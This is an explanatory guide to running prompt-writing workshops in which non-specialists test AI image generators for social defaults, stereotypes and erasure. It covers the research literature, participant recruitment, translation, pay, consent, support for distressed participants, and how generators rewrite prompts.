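# Prompt-writing workshops for finding social assumptions in AI image generators

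## What a prompt-writing workshop is and what it looks for

A prompt-writing workshop is a facilitated session in which people who are not AI specialists write their own descriptions, called prompts, for a text-to-image generator, then look at the pictures and discuss what they show that the prompts didn't specify. The image generator is the whole product that people use, including the image model, which is the trained network that turns text into a picture. The aim is to find social assumptions in the pictures, such as who the generator shows when the prompt is only "a doctor", or how it depicts an ordinary street in Pakistan.

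### How an image model turns words into a picture

Developers train an image model on a very large collection of pictures, each paired with a text description. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), which documents one recent model, lists web, licensed and synthetic pictures as its sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also lists data from partners and material that users and human trainers supply. AI models often write the descriptions, because those on the web are frequently missing or have little to do with the image. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images, uses AI-written captions for this reason, and the Ovis-Image team also recaptioned its pictures on a large scale. The training data therefore reflects what a captioning model tends to mention or leave out.

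In the most common design, called diffusion, the training program adds random noise to a picture and gives the network the spoiled version together with the caption. The network estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the network so that the next estimate will be a little better. After a great many rounds the network can start from pure noise and arrive at a new picture that fits a new text. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, describe the parts that do this work:

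1. A text encoder converts the prompt into long lists of numbers, which carry the associations the encoder picked up from its own training text and images.
2. The generating network starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps, with the numbers from the prompt steering each step.
3. A decoder expands the result, which up to this point exists in a compressed form, into the full-size image.

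Different starting noise gives a different picture from the same prompt, but not every generator starts from noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's 2025 image model as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place. The company declined to specify the design of that model's successor, Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The difference matters little for a workshop, because noise-based and autoregressive generators both use patterns from their training data to fill in whatever the prompt leaves unspecified.

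Those patterns can be stronger in the generated images than in the training data. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 measurement by Seshadri and colleagues in which about 10% of the images for the prompt "engineer" showed women, compared with 25% of the training examples. They also point to the compression step, which may permanently lose fine detail that is rare in the training pictures, such as certain skin tones or cultural objects. Guidance, a setting that makes the picture match the prompt more closely, is another cause. In the experiments reported in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), stronger guidance made the images more like a single prototypical picture, though some variety remained even at high settings. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues ran single prompts repeatedly through two image models and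 found surprisingly little visual variation.

Users reach the image model only through a larger system, the generator. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, checks the request before the image model receives it and checks the picture before the user sees it. Some generators also rewrite or elaborate the prompt, as does the "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Workshop participants therefore observe the whole generator, and they need further evidence to attribute what they find to the image model.

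### What one short prompt leaves open

Take the prompt "a doctor talking to a patient". Six words fix very little of the picture.

| | "A doctor talking to a patient" |
|---|---|
| Stated | A doctor, a patient, and that the doctor is talking to the patient |
| Implied | Two people, the doctor an adult, both clothed, in some place where they can talk |
| Open: the people | Gender, age, skin colour, build, disability, dress and religious signs, for each of the two |
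| Open: the relation | Who stands and who sits, who looks confident, whether a relative is in the room |
| Open: place and time | Country, hospital or home, rich or poor surroundings, decade |
| Open: the picture itself | Photograph or drawing, lighting, camera height, whose face the viewer sees |

An open attribute is a feature of the picture that the prompt neither states nor implies. If the writer changes the prompt to "an elderly woman doctor", that specifies age and gender but leaves the rest open. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, explain that even a careful writer cannot specify everything, because any description of reasonable length omits most of the visual information in a scene. Their example "a man counting money in a car" leaves open the look of the banknotes, the licence plate, and the side the steering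 wheel is on, all of which depend on the country. Even a camera angle can carry social meaning, since film-makers use low angles to make a person look powerful.

An English sentence about a doctor can give no hint of the doctor's gender, but a realistic picture of the doctor's face can hardly avoid it. Hutchinson and colleagues consider two ways around this. The model can keep the picture as vague as the text, with a stick figure, a blurred background or a person seen from behind, or it can return a set of pictures that covers the range of possible readings, though it is hard to decide what that range should be. If a model does neither, they expect it to rely on correlations in its training data, so "a boss addressing workers" might well produce a man. This was more a prediction than a measurement, since theirs was a position paper. Later tests support it for particular scenes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*,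 Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a wedding prompt that did not mention race on four image models, and all four produced a white couple.

### Defaults, diversity gaps, stereotypes and harms

People in a workshop will tend to call everything they dislike in a picture "bias". Four narrower terms help, because each needs different evidence.

A default is the value an image generator gives much more often than the alternatives to an attribute the prompt leaves open. One picture cannot establish a default. Even four pictures of male doctors are weak evidence, because a generator that produced men and women equally often would still produce all men in about one in sixteen sets of four. A default doesn't have to be objectionable. For example, sitters in portraits face the viewer by default, and few people would want to change that.

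A diversity gap is a shortfall in variety compared with a stated standard. If 30 of 100 pictures of a doctor show women, the gap is 20 percentage points against an equal split, 15 points against a country where 45% of doctors are women, and zero against a country where 30% are. Smith and colleagues call the equal split "demographic parity" and the match with real-world shares "proportional representation", and researchers use both. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its figures did not imply a single correct balance. Participants may apply a third standard, which is what they expect to see from their own lives. The result also depends on what is counted. A hundred pictures of a doctor talking to a patient could contain 100 men and 100 women and still show every doctor as a man and every patient as a woman.

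*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as alike in some characteristic and different from other groups, and treating that characteristic as a mark of really belonging. The characteristic may be flattering or neutral, as when people describe an immigrant group as naturally hard-working. Corvi and colleagues had text systems in mind, and a single sentence can generalise about a group. A single picture shows only a particular person, so in images the generalisation usually appears across a set, or in the pairing of a picture with its prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a portrait of a Black woman produced for the prompt "an angry person". Neither the portrait nor the prompt is offensive by itself, but together they may reproduce an old stereotype.

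Representational harm is the damage done when depictions place some social groups below others, demean them or leave them out. Corvi and colleagues distinguish a system's output from its effects in the world, and they locate the harm in the effects, when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. Workshop organizers can directly observe the pictures and the participants' reactions, but not the effects on everyone else. Besides stereotyping, Corvi and colleagues define demeaning, which disempowers a group by marking it as different, and erasure, which ignores differences that matter socially. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of people's experiences with the image model Stable Diffusion, uses a longer list of harms that includes unequal quality of service, where the system works worse for some groups.

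According to *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), omission, the harm of going unrepresented, can take at least two forms. A group may be absent altogether, or it may appear with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. The paper calls only the second form erasure. Erasure is hard for people outside the group to notice. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) collected several cases from focus groups with participants from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. A prompt for Bangladeshi Language Day produced pictures with Hindi writing, and pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans whom one participant took for Indian soldiers.

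Variety does not prevent any of this. One prompt in that study asked for the daily life of a Dalit person, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. A Dalit academic among the participants saw dirt, hardship and poverty in the results, but none of the community's songs, dances or celebrations. Adding women, children and old people would make such a set more varied, but every picture in it would still be demeaning. Conversely, a hundred pictures of capable women doctors in their forties would have a wide diversity gap in gender and age but demean nobody. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition* argues that research on fair AI has concentrated on distribution, meaning how often each group appears. Measuring distribution would not reveal that a varied set is demeaning.

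### Why the prompts should come from participants

The usual alternative is a fixed-prompt audit. Researchers choose the prompts in advance, often using a template such as "a photo of a [profession]", generate many images from each, and count what they show. These counts can be compared between generators and between years more reliably than results from a workshop's varied prompts. But the audit covers only what the researchers thought to include.

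*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from earlier interviews with industry teams. One team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning system, but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Shen and colleagues explain that auditors may lack the cultural background to recognise such problems or know where to look for them, and that some problems arise only in situations that nobody simulated.

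Participants contribute wording as well as topics. Some of the Bangladeshi participants in the South Asian study proposed "Deshi", the term for people from Bangladesh, where Pakistanis and Indians would write "Desi". The resulting images looked Rajasthani to them, and therefore Indian. An outside researcher would probably not have thought of testing that one-letter difference. Local knowledge also helps participants judge the images. For the prompt "Heer Ranjha", a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab, the images showed no woman, only a man dressed like a North Indian monarch. Someone who did not know the story could have missed the error. On a larger scale, *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found more cultural and linguistic variety in prompts from university communities in Ghana, Nigeria and India than in those from an online crowd, although participants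 in that study were trying to provoke harmful images.

Researchers can also lengthen their lists without a workshop, and some audits already have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, propose which attributes to examine. This is a cheap way to widen the search, but it doesn't involve anyone who knows what a Dalit family's Diwali looks like. Lists of stereotypes that people have already written down have a different weakness. They are only a rough guide to what a generator will draw. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 scenes built on stereotypes from text collections. In pictures from Qwen-Image, the image model they used for selection, the open prompt leaned towards the stereotype in only about a third of those scenes.

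### Where the method came from

Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the way users were already finding and investigating problems in software without researchers organising them. Their best-known case began in 2020, when a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call in which the software had erased a Black colleague. Twitter's automatic preview cropped the picture so that only Madland was visible. Madland posted that as well, and other users began to test the cropping with their own pictures, building on one another's results and offering counter-evidence. Twitter had tested the feature for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues divide such episodes into four phases: somebody notices a problem, others become aware of it, the group forms and tests hypotheses, and ideally the company fixes the problem. They contrast these audits,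 in which users decide what to try next, with crowdsourced audits, in which paid workers carry out small tasks that somebody else has designed.

Spontaneous audits depend on luck and an audience, and researchers soon looked for ways to organise them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes early efforts to use the strengths of ordinary users where expert-led audits fall short. Workshops are part of this effort. Users still choose what to test, but they also have a facilitator, a common task and a record.

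The 2023 South Asian study came close to this form. Qadri and colleagues recruited 36 people (15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh), and each attended two 90-minute focus groups. In the first session, participants discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures. They then wrote full-sentence prompts in a survey and suggested festivals, landmarks, artists and historical figures. Between the sessions, the research team combined and tested the suggestions, built a set of 120 prompts, and ran each on two of four image models. In the second session, every participant reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

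Three kinds of failure emerged from these discussions. The image models did not recognise some cultural subjects, and rendered Monet's style well but not Tagore's. They defaulted to dominant cultures, so that "a photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches and "South Asian family" produced people in Indian dress. They also repeated tropes. "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with rickshaws, where a Pakistani participant had hoped for markets, frescoes and old woodwork. The image models of 2023 are obsolete, but people have reported similar problems since. *Beyond Bias* (2026) records that at workshops in India, including a session in New Delhi in October 2025, prompts about Mughal miniatures frequently produced generic royal-court scenes with symmetrical palaces.

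Qadri and colleagues call their study community-centered rather than participatory because, for reasons of time and safety, the researchers generated the images beforehand and chose which ones to show. They also decided some of the wording, changing "A day in Lahore" to "People spending their day in Lahore" because the first version might have produced pictures of daylight instead of the city. This was sensible because each participant would see only a few prompts, but it also removed a failure that an ordinary user in Lahore could well run into.

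The phrase "participatory prompting" comes from research on spreadsheets rather than bias. In *Participatory prompting*, Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out where AI could help people analyse spreadsheet data. In each turn of their interview, the participant states a request, and the researcher rewrites it with phrases known to work well and sends it to the chatbot. The participant reads the answer, the researcher asks for a reaction, and the two settle on the next request. The researcher rewrites the requests because people without experience may get poor answers from a capable system and underrate it. This rewriting would damage a search for defaults, which studies what participants leave unsaid, because a researcher who improves the prompt specifies details that the participant had left open. The questions asked after each answer transfer better, particularly whether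 anything was confusing or surprising.

In a prompt-writing workshop, participants choose the words that go into the image generator. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists used DALL-E 3 through a website that logged every prompt and refusal, and they presented their work to one another in weekly sessions. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), 21 people with disabilities or health conditions wrote and edited their own prompts. Some workshops only partly fit this description. The 34 participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) generated images together, but they started from fill-in sentences adapted from a party game and added cultural details step by step. Fill-in sentences make the images easier to compare but give participants less choice over the wording.

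### The order of work

A workshop and its analysis run through seven steps:

1. Recruit the participants, since their languages and interests affect every later choice.
2. Choose the image generator, and record its version, its settings and anything it does to the prompt.
3. Set the writing task, in words that suggest as little as possible about what to write or find.
4. Have the participants revise their prompts and discuss the images, keeping every version.
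5. Judge the images against written criteria, after deciding whose judgement counts for which question.
6. Test each apparent default by running the unchanged prompt many more times, and by comparing it with a prompt that differs in one word or phrase.
7. Interpret the results, separating what the participants brought to the session from what the generator supplied.

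## Choosing the participants, the host and the scale

Whom to invite depends on the workshop's purpose. A workshop meant mainly to teach participants how an image generator behaves calls for people whom AI projects usually leave out, in a group small enough that a facilitator can sit with anyone who gets stuck. One meant to discover problems that no researcher has thought of testing needs people who differ from one another and know things the organisers don't. One meant to build a large collection of prompts and pictures that developers can use as test data needs hundreds of contributors or many weeks of work, with common instructions and a record of who wrote what.

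One session can rarely do all of this well. A facilitator who suggests better wording for a prompt helps a beginner enjoy the session but also changes the evidence. Weekly quotas produce plenty of data, but few people would choose to learn that way. A small project in East London and a very large one at universities in Africa and India made almost opposite choices.

### Public learning: 22 people in Tower Hamlets

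*Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes six two-hour workshops held in July 2023 in that London borough, which has high rates of poverty and early death. The participants all had several long-term illnesses and took several medicines. The organisers wanted them to help set priorities for AI-Multiply, a research project that applies machine learning to health records. In the first four sessions, participants drew their symptoms on outlines of a body, made collages about medicines and health services, and modelled clay. The fifth session introduced them to AI through OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and the sixth was for evaluation.

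The host, a local charity called Social Action for Health, invited 22 people through its English classes, parenting groups and men's mental health groups. None of them had advised on research before. In this group, 68% identified as Bengali, whereas patient panels tend to attract white, retired, middle-class volunteers. Three people spoke English as their first language, 13 as an additional language, and six did not speak it. Many were new readers and were still learning to use a laptop. An interpreter from the charity attended every session, and one participant said that without the translation they would have left on the first day. The charity's staff kept in touch by WhatsApp and telephone and made sure that the reimbursement forms did not put people off. Nobody dropped out over the six sessions.

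For the DALL-E 2 session, the team supplied laptops with a ready-made login so nobody had to enter a personal email address. Participants could ask for pictures of anything, typing the prompt themselves or dictating it to a researcher. Many chose their illnesses and their neighbourhood as subjects. They asked for a "Tower Hamlets woman carrying shopping", for pictures of diabetes and fibromyalgia, and for tingling sensations shown as lightning. One prompt, "diabetic in Tower Hamlets in the style of shaha buddin", referred to the famous Bangladeshi artist Shahabuddin, but the pictures didn't reproduce his style.

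Many of the pictures showed white people in westernised artistic styles unless the prompt specifically asked for something else. This surprised the participants, many of whom had thought of AI as highly knowledgeable and accurate. Their surprise was a good result for a session meant to familiarise people with AI, but the pictures are weak evidence about DALL-E 2. The team did not design the session to measure bias, and Remfry and colleagues do not count the pictures or report how many of the prompts left ethnicity open. The Shahabuddin prompt is more useful to a researcher because it led to a specific failure that anyone can test again.

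Some participants in the session were uncomfortable using a laptop, even with an interpreter and a researcher beside them, and some did not find it engaging. Next time, the team would consider explaining the technology differently or using only offline activities. A prompt-writing workshop can't be entirely offline, but one facilitator could type for a whole table and project the pictures on a wall.

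### Test data: four universities and 12 weeks

Rastogi and colleagues built a test dataset called PLACES through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They wanted prompts that look harmless but lead to harmful pictures. They signed contracts with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and the Indian cities of Mangalore (Karnataka) and Phagwara (Punjab). They avoided capitals and India's largest cities, and chose one Indian site in the north and one in the south because the languages differ. Each contract provided for up to 15 staff as supervisors and up to 200 adult students, who were to produce 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks.

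The training began with online workshops on image generators, kinds of harm, and the difference between openly harmful prompts and innocent-looking ones. Students then attended events at the universities, where they tried the software and thought up prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. Some of the Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft. During the 12 weeks, the supervisors gave students daily feedback and checked their submissions. The researchers met the supervisors every week and sent monthly examples of original prompts to encourage and repetitive ones to avoid.

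The supervisors' role came partly from an earlier project called World Wide Dishes, in which people from many countries contributed pictures and descriptions of food. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project's "community ambassadors" built trust with contributors, made it practical for people to take part, and explained community values to the project so that the data made sense. A charity's staff can do the same work, as they did in Tower Hamlets. A university lecturer has authority over students, so although PLACES allowed students to leave at any time without consequences, a student may still find it harder to refuse a lecturer than a charity worker.

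The students submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a picture. The dataset records 524 different submitters, although the true number may be higher, since 58% of the Karnataka records lack an identifier. No small workshop could produce this much material, but a collection made this way is of limited use for finding defaults. The researchers' monthly feedback discouraged short, broad prompts such as "Indian man", which leave the most attributes open. Students also submitted only the pictures they judged harmful, so the dataset can't show how often an ordinary prompt goes wrong.

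### Did local recruitment change the prompts?

Several of the same researchers had already run an open contest online with a very similar interface. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes its first round, which offered places on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish instead of pay. The organisers advertised on X and on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and held hackathons at colleges that included Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something. Although the contest was open to the whole world, it mostly reached people who already followed AI research. Judging by web traffic, more than half of the participants were in North America. The page for writing prompts had no visitors from Africa, so the organisers ran a campaign in sub-Saharan Africa for the second round.

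Rastogi and colleagues compared PLACES with a version of the Nibbler data that had 104 submitters:

| | PLACES | Adversarial Nibbler |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 26,139 | 3,025 |
| Different prompts | 20,553 | 2,396 |
| Recorded submitters | 524 | 104 |
| Prompts with a cultural reference | 58% | 74% |
| Languages detected | 25 to 55 in each region | 21 |

Perhaps unexpectedly, a smaller share of prompts contained a cultural reference in PLACES than in Nibbler, the online contest. The researchers count "vedic school" as a cultural reference, but not "school". The share was 50% in Punjab, 55% in Karnataka, 56% in Ghana and 71% in Nigeria, which was still slightly below the contest's share. The references in PLACES covered a wider range of categories, however, with higher rates for food, places, social relations, rituals, recreation and law, while the Nibbler references were more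 often about art.

That leaning may account for part of the 74%. The most common word pairs in Nibbler prompts that led to sexual pictures included the names of artists such as Alphonse Mucha and Boris Vallejo, which people add to get a certain style. If such names counted as cultural references, a high share is poor evidence of local knowledge. A large part of the Nibbler data had no counterpart in PLACES, and most of that material came from a single submitter, so one person's habits can look like variety across a group. Organisers can guard against this by giving each participant an anonymous code and reporting how many people, as well as how many prompts, touched on a topic.

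The comparison also has weaknesses. The ranking of categories is provisional because a language model sorted the references. In a test on 93 prompts, the model almost always recognised whether a prompt contained a cultural reference, but it put only a quarter of the food references in the right category, and the test included very few of them. The language counts are probably too high in both datasets, since the software that produced them also detected languages, such as Greek and Russian, that people in these regions are unlikely to speak. Most importantly, the PLACES students not only lived in different places from the online crowd but also had training, pay, supervisors, and weekly encouragement to draw on their surroundings and their own experience. Local recruitment and this support together probably widened the range of topics, but the comparison can't show how much of that came from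 recruiting locally.

Students also don't represent their regions. Rastogi and colleagues point out that their student participants were younger and better educated than the people around them, and probably more exposed to Western media. People in a charity's English class in Kano or Mangalore would have written different prompts.

### How many people, and how different from one another

When a workshop is meant for public learning, the number of facilitators limits its size. *Using Generative AI to Co-Design Digital Mental Health Interventions With Adolescents* (Dallison, Moffett and colleagues, 2025) describes South African workshops in which three or four teenagers shared each laptop with a fieldworker, and a technician was available to fix network problems. Even so, 18 of the 23 participants needed help with their prompts.

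The number of participants needed to find an unknown problem depends on how many members of the community would notice it. If one in ten would notice and mention a certain error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 57% for eight people and 90% for 22. If only one in fifty would, 22 people have a 36% chance of catching it, and reaching 90% takes about 114. Small workshops are therefore good at finding problems that many members of a community would notice, but they often miss rarer ones. The real chances are lower, because somebody must first write a prompt that brings out the error.

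The formula also assumes that participants are independent of one another, and people recruited through one network often aren't. *Back to the Communities* recruited through email, LinkedIn, personal networks and referrals from earlier recruits. Of its 34 participants, 29 described themselves as experts in a relevant subject. That suited its purpose of designing a method for evaluating images, but it would be a poor way to learn what ordinary users type. Two hosts with different memberships will probably uncover more social assumptions than one host with twice as many people. *Beyond Bias* spread more than 200 participants over nine workshops, which also let the organisers improve their software after each one.

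A workshop that draws participants from many communities can end up with too few from each. World Wide Dishes circulated a web form on social media, in WhatsApp groups and through mailing lists of regional AI communities. According to *The World Wide recipe* (2024), this brought in 201 contributors representing 106 countries, or about two per country. Two people are a start for learning what dishes might exist in a place, which was the project's aim. But if one or two people object to a picture, organizers can't tell whether the rest of their community would too. A workshop on misrepresentation needs several participants from the same community, including some who are likely to disagree.

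The host affects who feels able to speak as well as who comes. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), each blind or low-vision participant attended with a sighted partner they already knew, and each pair had its own workshop so that they could talk openly. However, this meant that each pair heard only its own opinions.

### Language, and who types

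Requiring English narrows the group of possible participants. The South African study accepted only teenagers who were comfortable reading, writing and speaking English, because in April 2023 the researchers knew of no generative AI tool that worked well in Xitsonga, the local language. Some participants still struggled to write prompts. When one said that they had ideas but didn't know how to phrase them, a fieldworker offered to translate from Xitsonga. The PLACES students could write in any language, but the training and materials were in English. Rastogi and colleagues suspect this led the students to use English more and treat the task more academically.

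Translation lets more people take part, but it can change which attributes a prompt leaves open. Bengali uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so an interpreter translating a Bengali sentence about a doctor into English may have to choose a gender the speaker never mentioned. Hindi can cause the reverse problem. The verb in a Hindi sentence meaning "the doctor is talking to a patient" can show that the doctor is a woman, but the English version loses this. If the generator then draws a man, participants may blame its defaults when the translation had dropped the doctor's gender. The *Beyond Bias* workshops offered automatic translation of prompts from Hindi into English, which helps people who think in Hindi but carries the same risk. Organisers should keep both the original words and the translation, and have a bilingual person check the pairs afterwards.

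Typing for participants needs similar care. Helpers who take dictation tend to complete fragments or correct the spelling of names. It is better to type exactly what the person said, read it back, and ask before changing anything. Helpers also need to know the purpose of the session. In South Africa, one participant complained of getting a picture of a white person, and a fieldworker replied, "If you want an African, you should mention that." The advice was sensible because the teenagers were there to make pictures they liked for a mental health app. In a workshop looking for defaults, the same complaint would count as a finding, and the facilitator would need to save the original prompt and picture before anyone changed the wording.

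Dallison and colleagues report that 13 of the 23 participants noticed cultural biases, particularly in the images. One asked for village houses, got buildings unlike any in their own village, and suggested that village houses in other countries might look like that. Another participant might not have voiced such a polite explanation. Facilitators who speak the participants' language are more likely to hear these remarks, and the South African team held its group discussion mostly in Xitsonga.

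Some participants may also be unable to see the images. In the *Community-Informed Rubrics* study, the facilitator gave a verbal description of each image before asking whether it could represent the object in question. Whoever writes the description can affect the results, because listeners can't object to a person's skin colour or the condition of a house if the description omits it.

Equipment can exclude people too. Hall and colleagues note that companies that hire people for data work sometimes flag contributors as fraudulent when several appear to share an account, although sharing is common in households with one computer. Giving participants ready-made logins, as in Tower Hamlets, avoids this problem.

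### Pay

Pay varied widely between these projects:

| Project | What participants received |
|---|---|
| Tower Hamlets | Supermarket vouchers for each workshop |
| PLACES | $120 to $150 on average, through the university |
| South African workshops | No money for their time, but transport, tea, lunch and travel expenses |
| *Community-Informed Rubrics* | £75 |
| Adversarial Nibbler | A leaderboard and a chance to publish |

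Leaderboards attract people who want public recognition for winning, and the chance to publish attracts researchers, but neither is much use to someone who would lose a day's wages by attending. Community-led data projects like World Wide Dishes rely largely on volunteers, so in principle anyone can take part, but this favours people with spare time. Vouchers and travel money make it easier for others to attend, and in Tower Hamlets the charity also spared participants much of the paperwork.

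How payment is calculated also matters. The Indian universities in PLACES gave a fixed group of students weekly quotas and a fixed payment, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid for each prompt and added certificates or internet data. Paying by the prompt might encourage people to produce many quick variations, but the published totals don't show whether it did. Ghana and Nigeria had the highest and lowest averages, at about 61 and 26 different prompts per recorded submitter, while Punjab, with its fixed payment, had about 44. For a workshop of a few hours, a flat payment for attending is the easier choice, because participants have no reason to hurry and can spend half an hour on one puzzling picture without losing money.

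### Consent

Participants need to understand the study before they can consent to it, and many will never have used an image generator. In South Africa, 22 of the 23 had not. A fieldworker with experience in the area visited them at home and explained the study in English and Xitsonga. Those under 18 also needed written consent from a parent or other caregiver. The Tower Hamlets team had its information sheet and consent form professionally translated into Bengali, and also went through them aloud because a translated form is little help to someone still learning to read. Participants who had agreed to be photographed wore lanyards of a different colour so that a photographer could identify them.

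Prompts need as much protection as photographs. The Tower Hamlets participants wrote about their own illnesses, and some of the South African teenagers named characters after themselves and their friends. An online generator sends this text to the company that runs it. Facilitators should tell participants this before anyone starts typing, and ask them not to use full names. The consent form can list the audio recording, photographs, prompts, generated pictures and quotations separately, because someone may be happy to have their picture exhibited but not want their words in a public dataset.

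### Distressing images

Some participants will see their own group demeaned, and the people best able to recognise an insult are often the ones it hurts. PLACES warned students about disturbing pictures, let them withdraw at any time, and suggested short working periods and frequent breaks. In Punjab the budget also covered a counsellor, and about 39% of the students there used the service. That figure is hard to interpret because it does not separate students upset by the pictures from those who wanted free counselling for other reasons, and the other three sites had no comparable service. It does show that students will use a counsellor when one is available.

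A study of chatbots provides better evidence of distress. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. Their distress rose sharply, by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. Their regard for their group fell by about half a standard deviation, while their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and participants also described a sense of purpose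 in protecting others.

The study had no comparison group, and its task was harsher than the one in an ordinary prompt-writing workshop because the participants were looking for insults. Someone who types "a family dinner in my village" is less likely to encounter an insult but also less prepared for one, and people take in a picture before they can decide not to look.

Kim and colleagues planned for possible harm from the start, and their recruitment notice warned of offensive material. They used a questionnaire to screen out seven applicants with signs of trauma, and gave those applicants information about counselling. Researchers with training in counselling watched for distress during the session, and anyone could stop early on full pay. Afterwards, participants had a short guided meditation, an interview and a debriefing, with free counselling contacts for a week. A community group running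 a single afternoon can't match all of this, but at little cost it can give a warning, let people stop without losing money, and hold a break before the discussion. Even where a group can afford screening, it may exclude the people with the most direct experience of the prejudice in question.

A workshop could make disturbing images less of a shock by blurring every image on a shared screen until someone clicks on it, so that the whole room doesn't immediately see what one person's prompt produced. The Nibbler project blurred images this way for the professional raters who checked submissions. The organisers hired these raters because they thought it unethical to make contestants check one another's disturbing pictures. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), which draws on the experience of content moderators, adds that fixed lists of precautions go out of date as the technology changes. It recommends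 that somebody keep asking testers what they need, much as newsrooms have used ombudspeople after a crisis. In a workshop, this can be a member of the host's staff who has no other task that day.

### Who owns the prompts and pictures

Participants in *Back to the Communities* wanted communities to be involved in evaluating image generators, but they feared that outsiders would extract cultural knowledge and that communities would lose control of it. One suggested that generators should refuse to depict communities that did not want to appear in training data. The worry applies to workshops because participants often supply knowledge that developers lack. When they explain why a picture of a ritual is wrong, for example, they also describe how to draw it correctly.

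The projects shared their results in different ways. PLACES removed personal identifiers and published the prompts with the students' explanations, but people who want the pictures must apply to the research team. This protects individuals and makes misuse harder, but the researchers decide who gets access. At a *Beyond Bias* workshop at the Royal College of Art in London, participants chose whether to share their datasets publicly and let them contribute to training future AI models. In Tower Hamlets, more than 80 people visited a local exhibition of the finished work, and the charity still uses the work.

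Organisers who only want public learning may not need to keep the prompts. Those who keep them should ask participants about sharing before the session and again at the end, when people know what they have made. They should also give a date after which participants can no longer withdraw their prompts, because the team can't recall copies that others have downloaded or used to train a model.

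## Choosing the image generator and recording what it does to a prompt

Someone who types "a doctor talking to a patient" into ChatGPT is writing to a chat model, which may use earlier conversations and rewrite the request before passing it on. Filters check the request, the image model generates a picture, and more filters check the picture. If the doctor in the picture is a man, several of these steps could be responsible. Organisers can't control them all, but they can choose a generator that makes more of them visible and keep a record that lets others work out later which steps led to a result.

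### Chat context and memory

The Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* recommends a new chat for each independent picture, because pictures made earlier in a chat influence later ones. If a participant asks for a woman surgeon and then for "a nurse" in the same chat, the nurse may be female only because the surgeon was. In the version of the tool that OpenAI offers to programmers, the default setting lets the image model either draw a new picture or edit one already in the conversation. Participants could then mistake several edits of one picture for a lack of variety in the faces the system generates.

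ChatGPT may also use what it has stored about a person to personalise its responses, according to OpenAI's help pages. *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a May 2026 update that let paying users' chats draw on past conversations, saved memories, files and a connected Gmail account. A participant who has spent a month asking about hospitals in Lagos might get a picture of a Nigerian doctor when the person beside them gets a white one, and both might attribute the difference to the image model. Location could matter too, since in 2025 OpenAI described an eventual goal of fitting the pictures from vague prompts to the place where the user lives.

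### Prompt rewriting

Prompt rewriting automatically changes the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt specifies that the otter, not the cat, wears the scarf, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly", in a "warm, heartwarming style". In a prompt about people, additions like these could concern age, dress or social class.

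Developers have also changed their systems to make pictures of people more varied. In July 2022 OpenAI made such a change to DALL-E 2 for prompts that did not specify race or gender. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum that month was titled "OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse". In early 2024 users found that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and in February Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The image model is very unlikely to have learned to draw such soldiers from photographs of the real army, so the variety almost certainly came from something Google had added.

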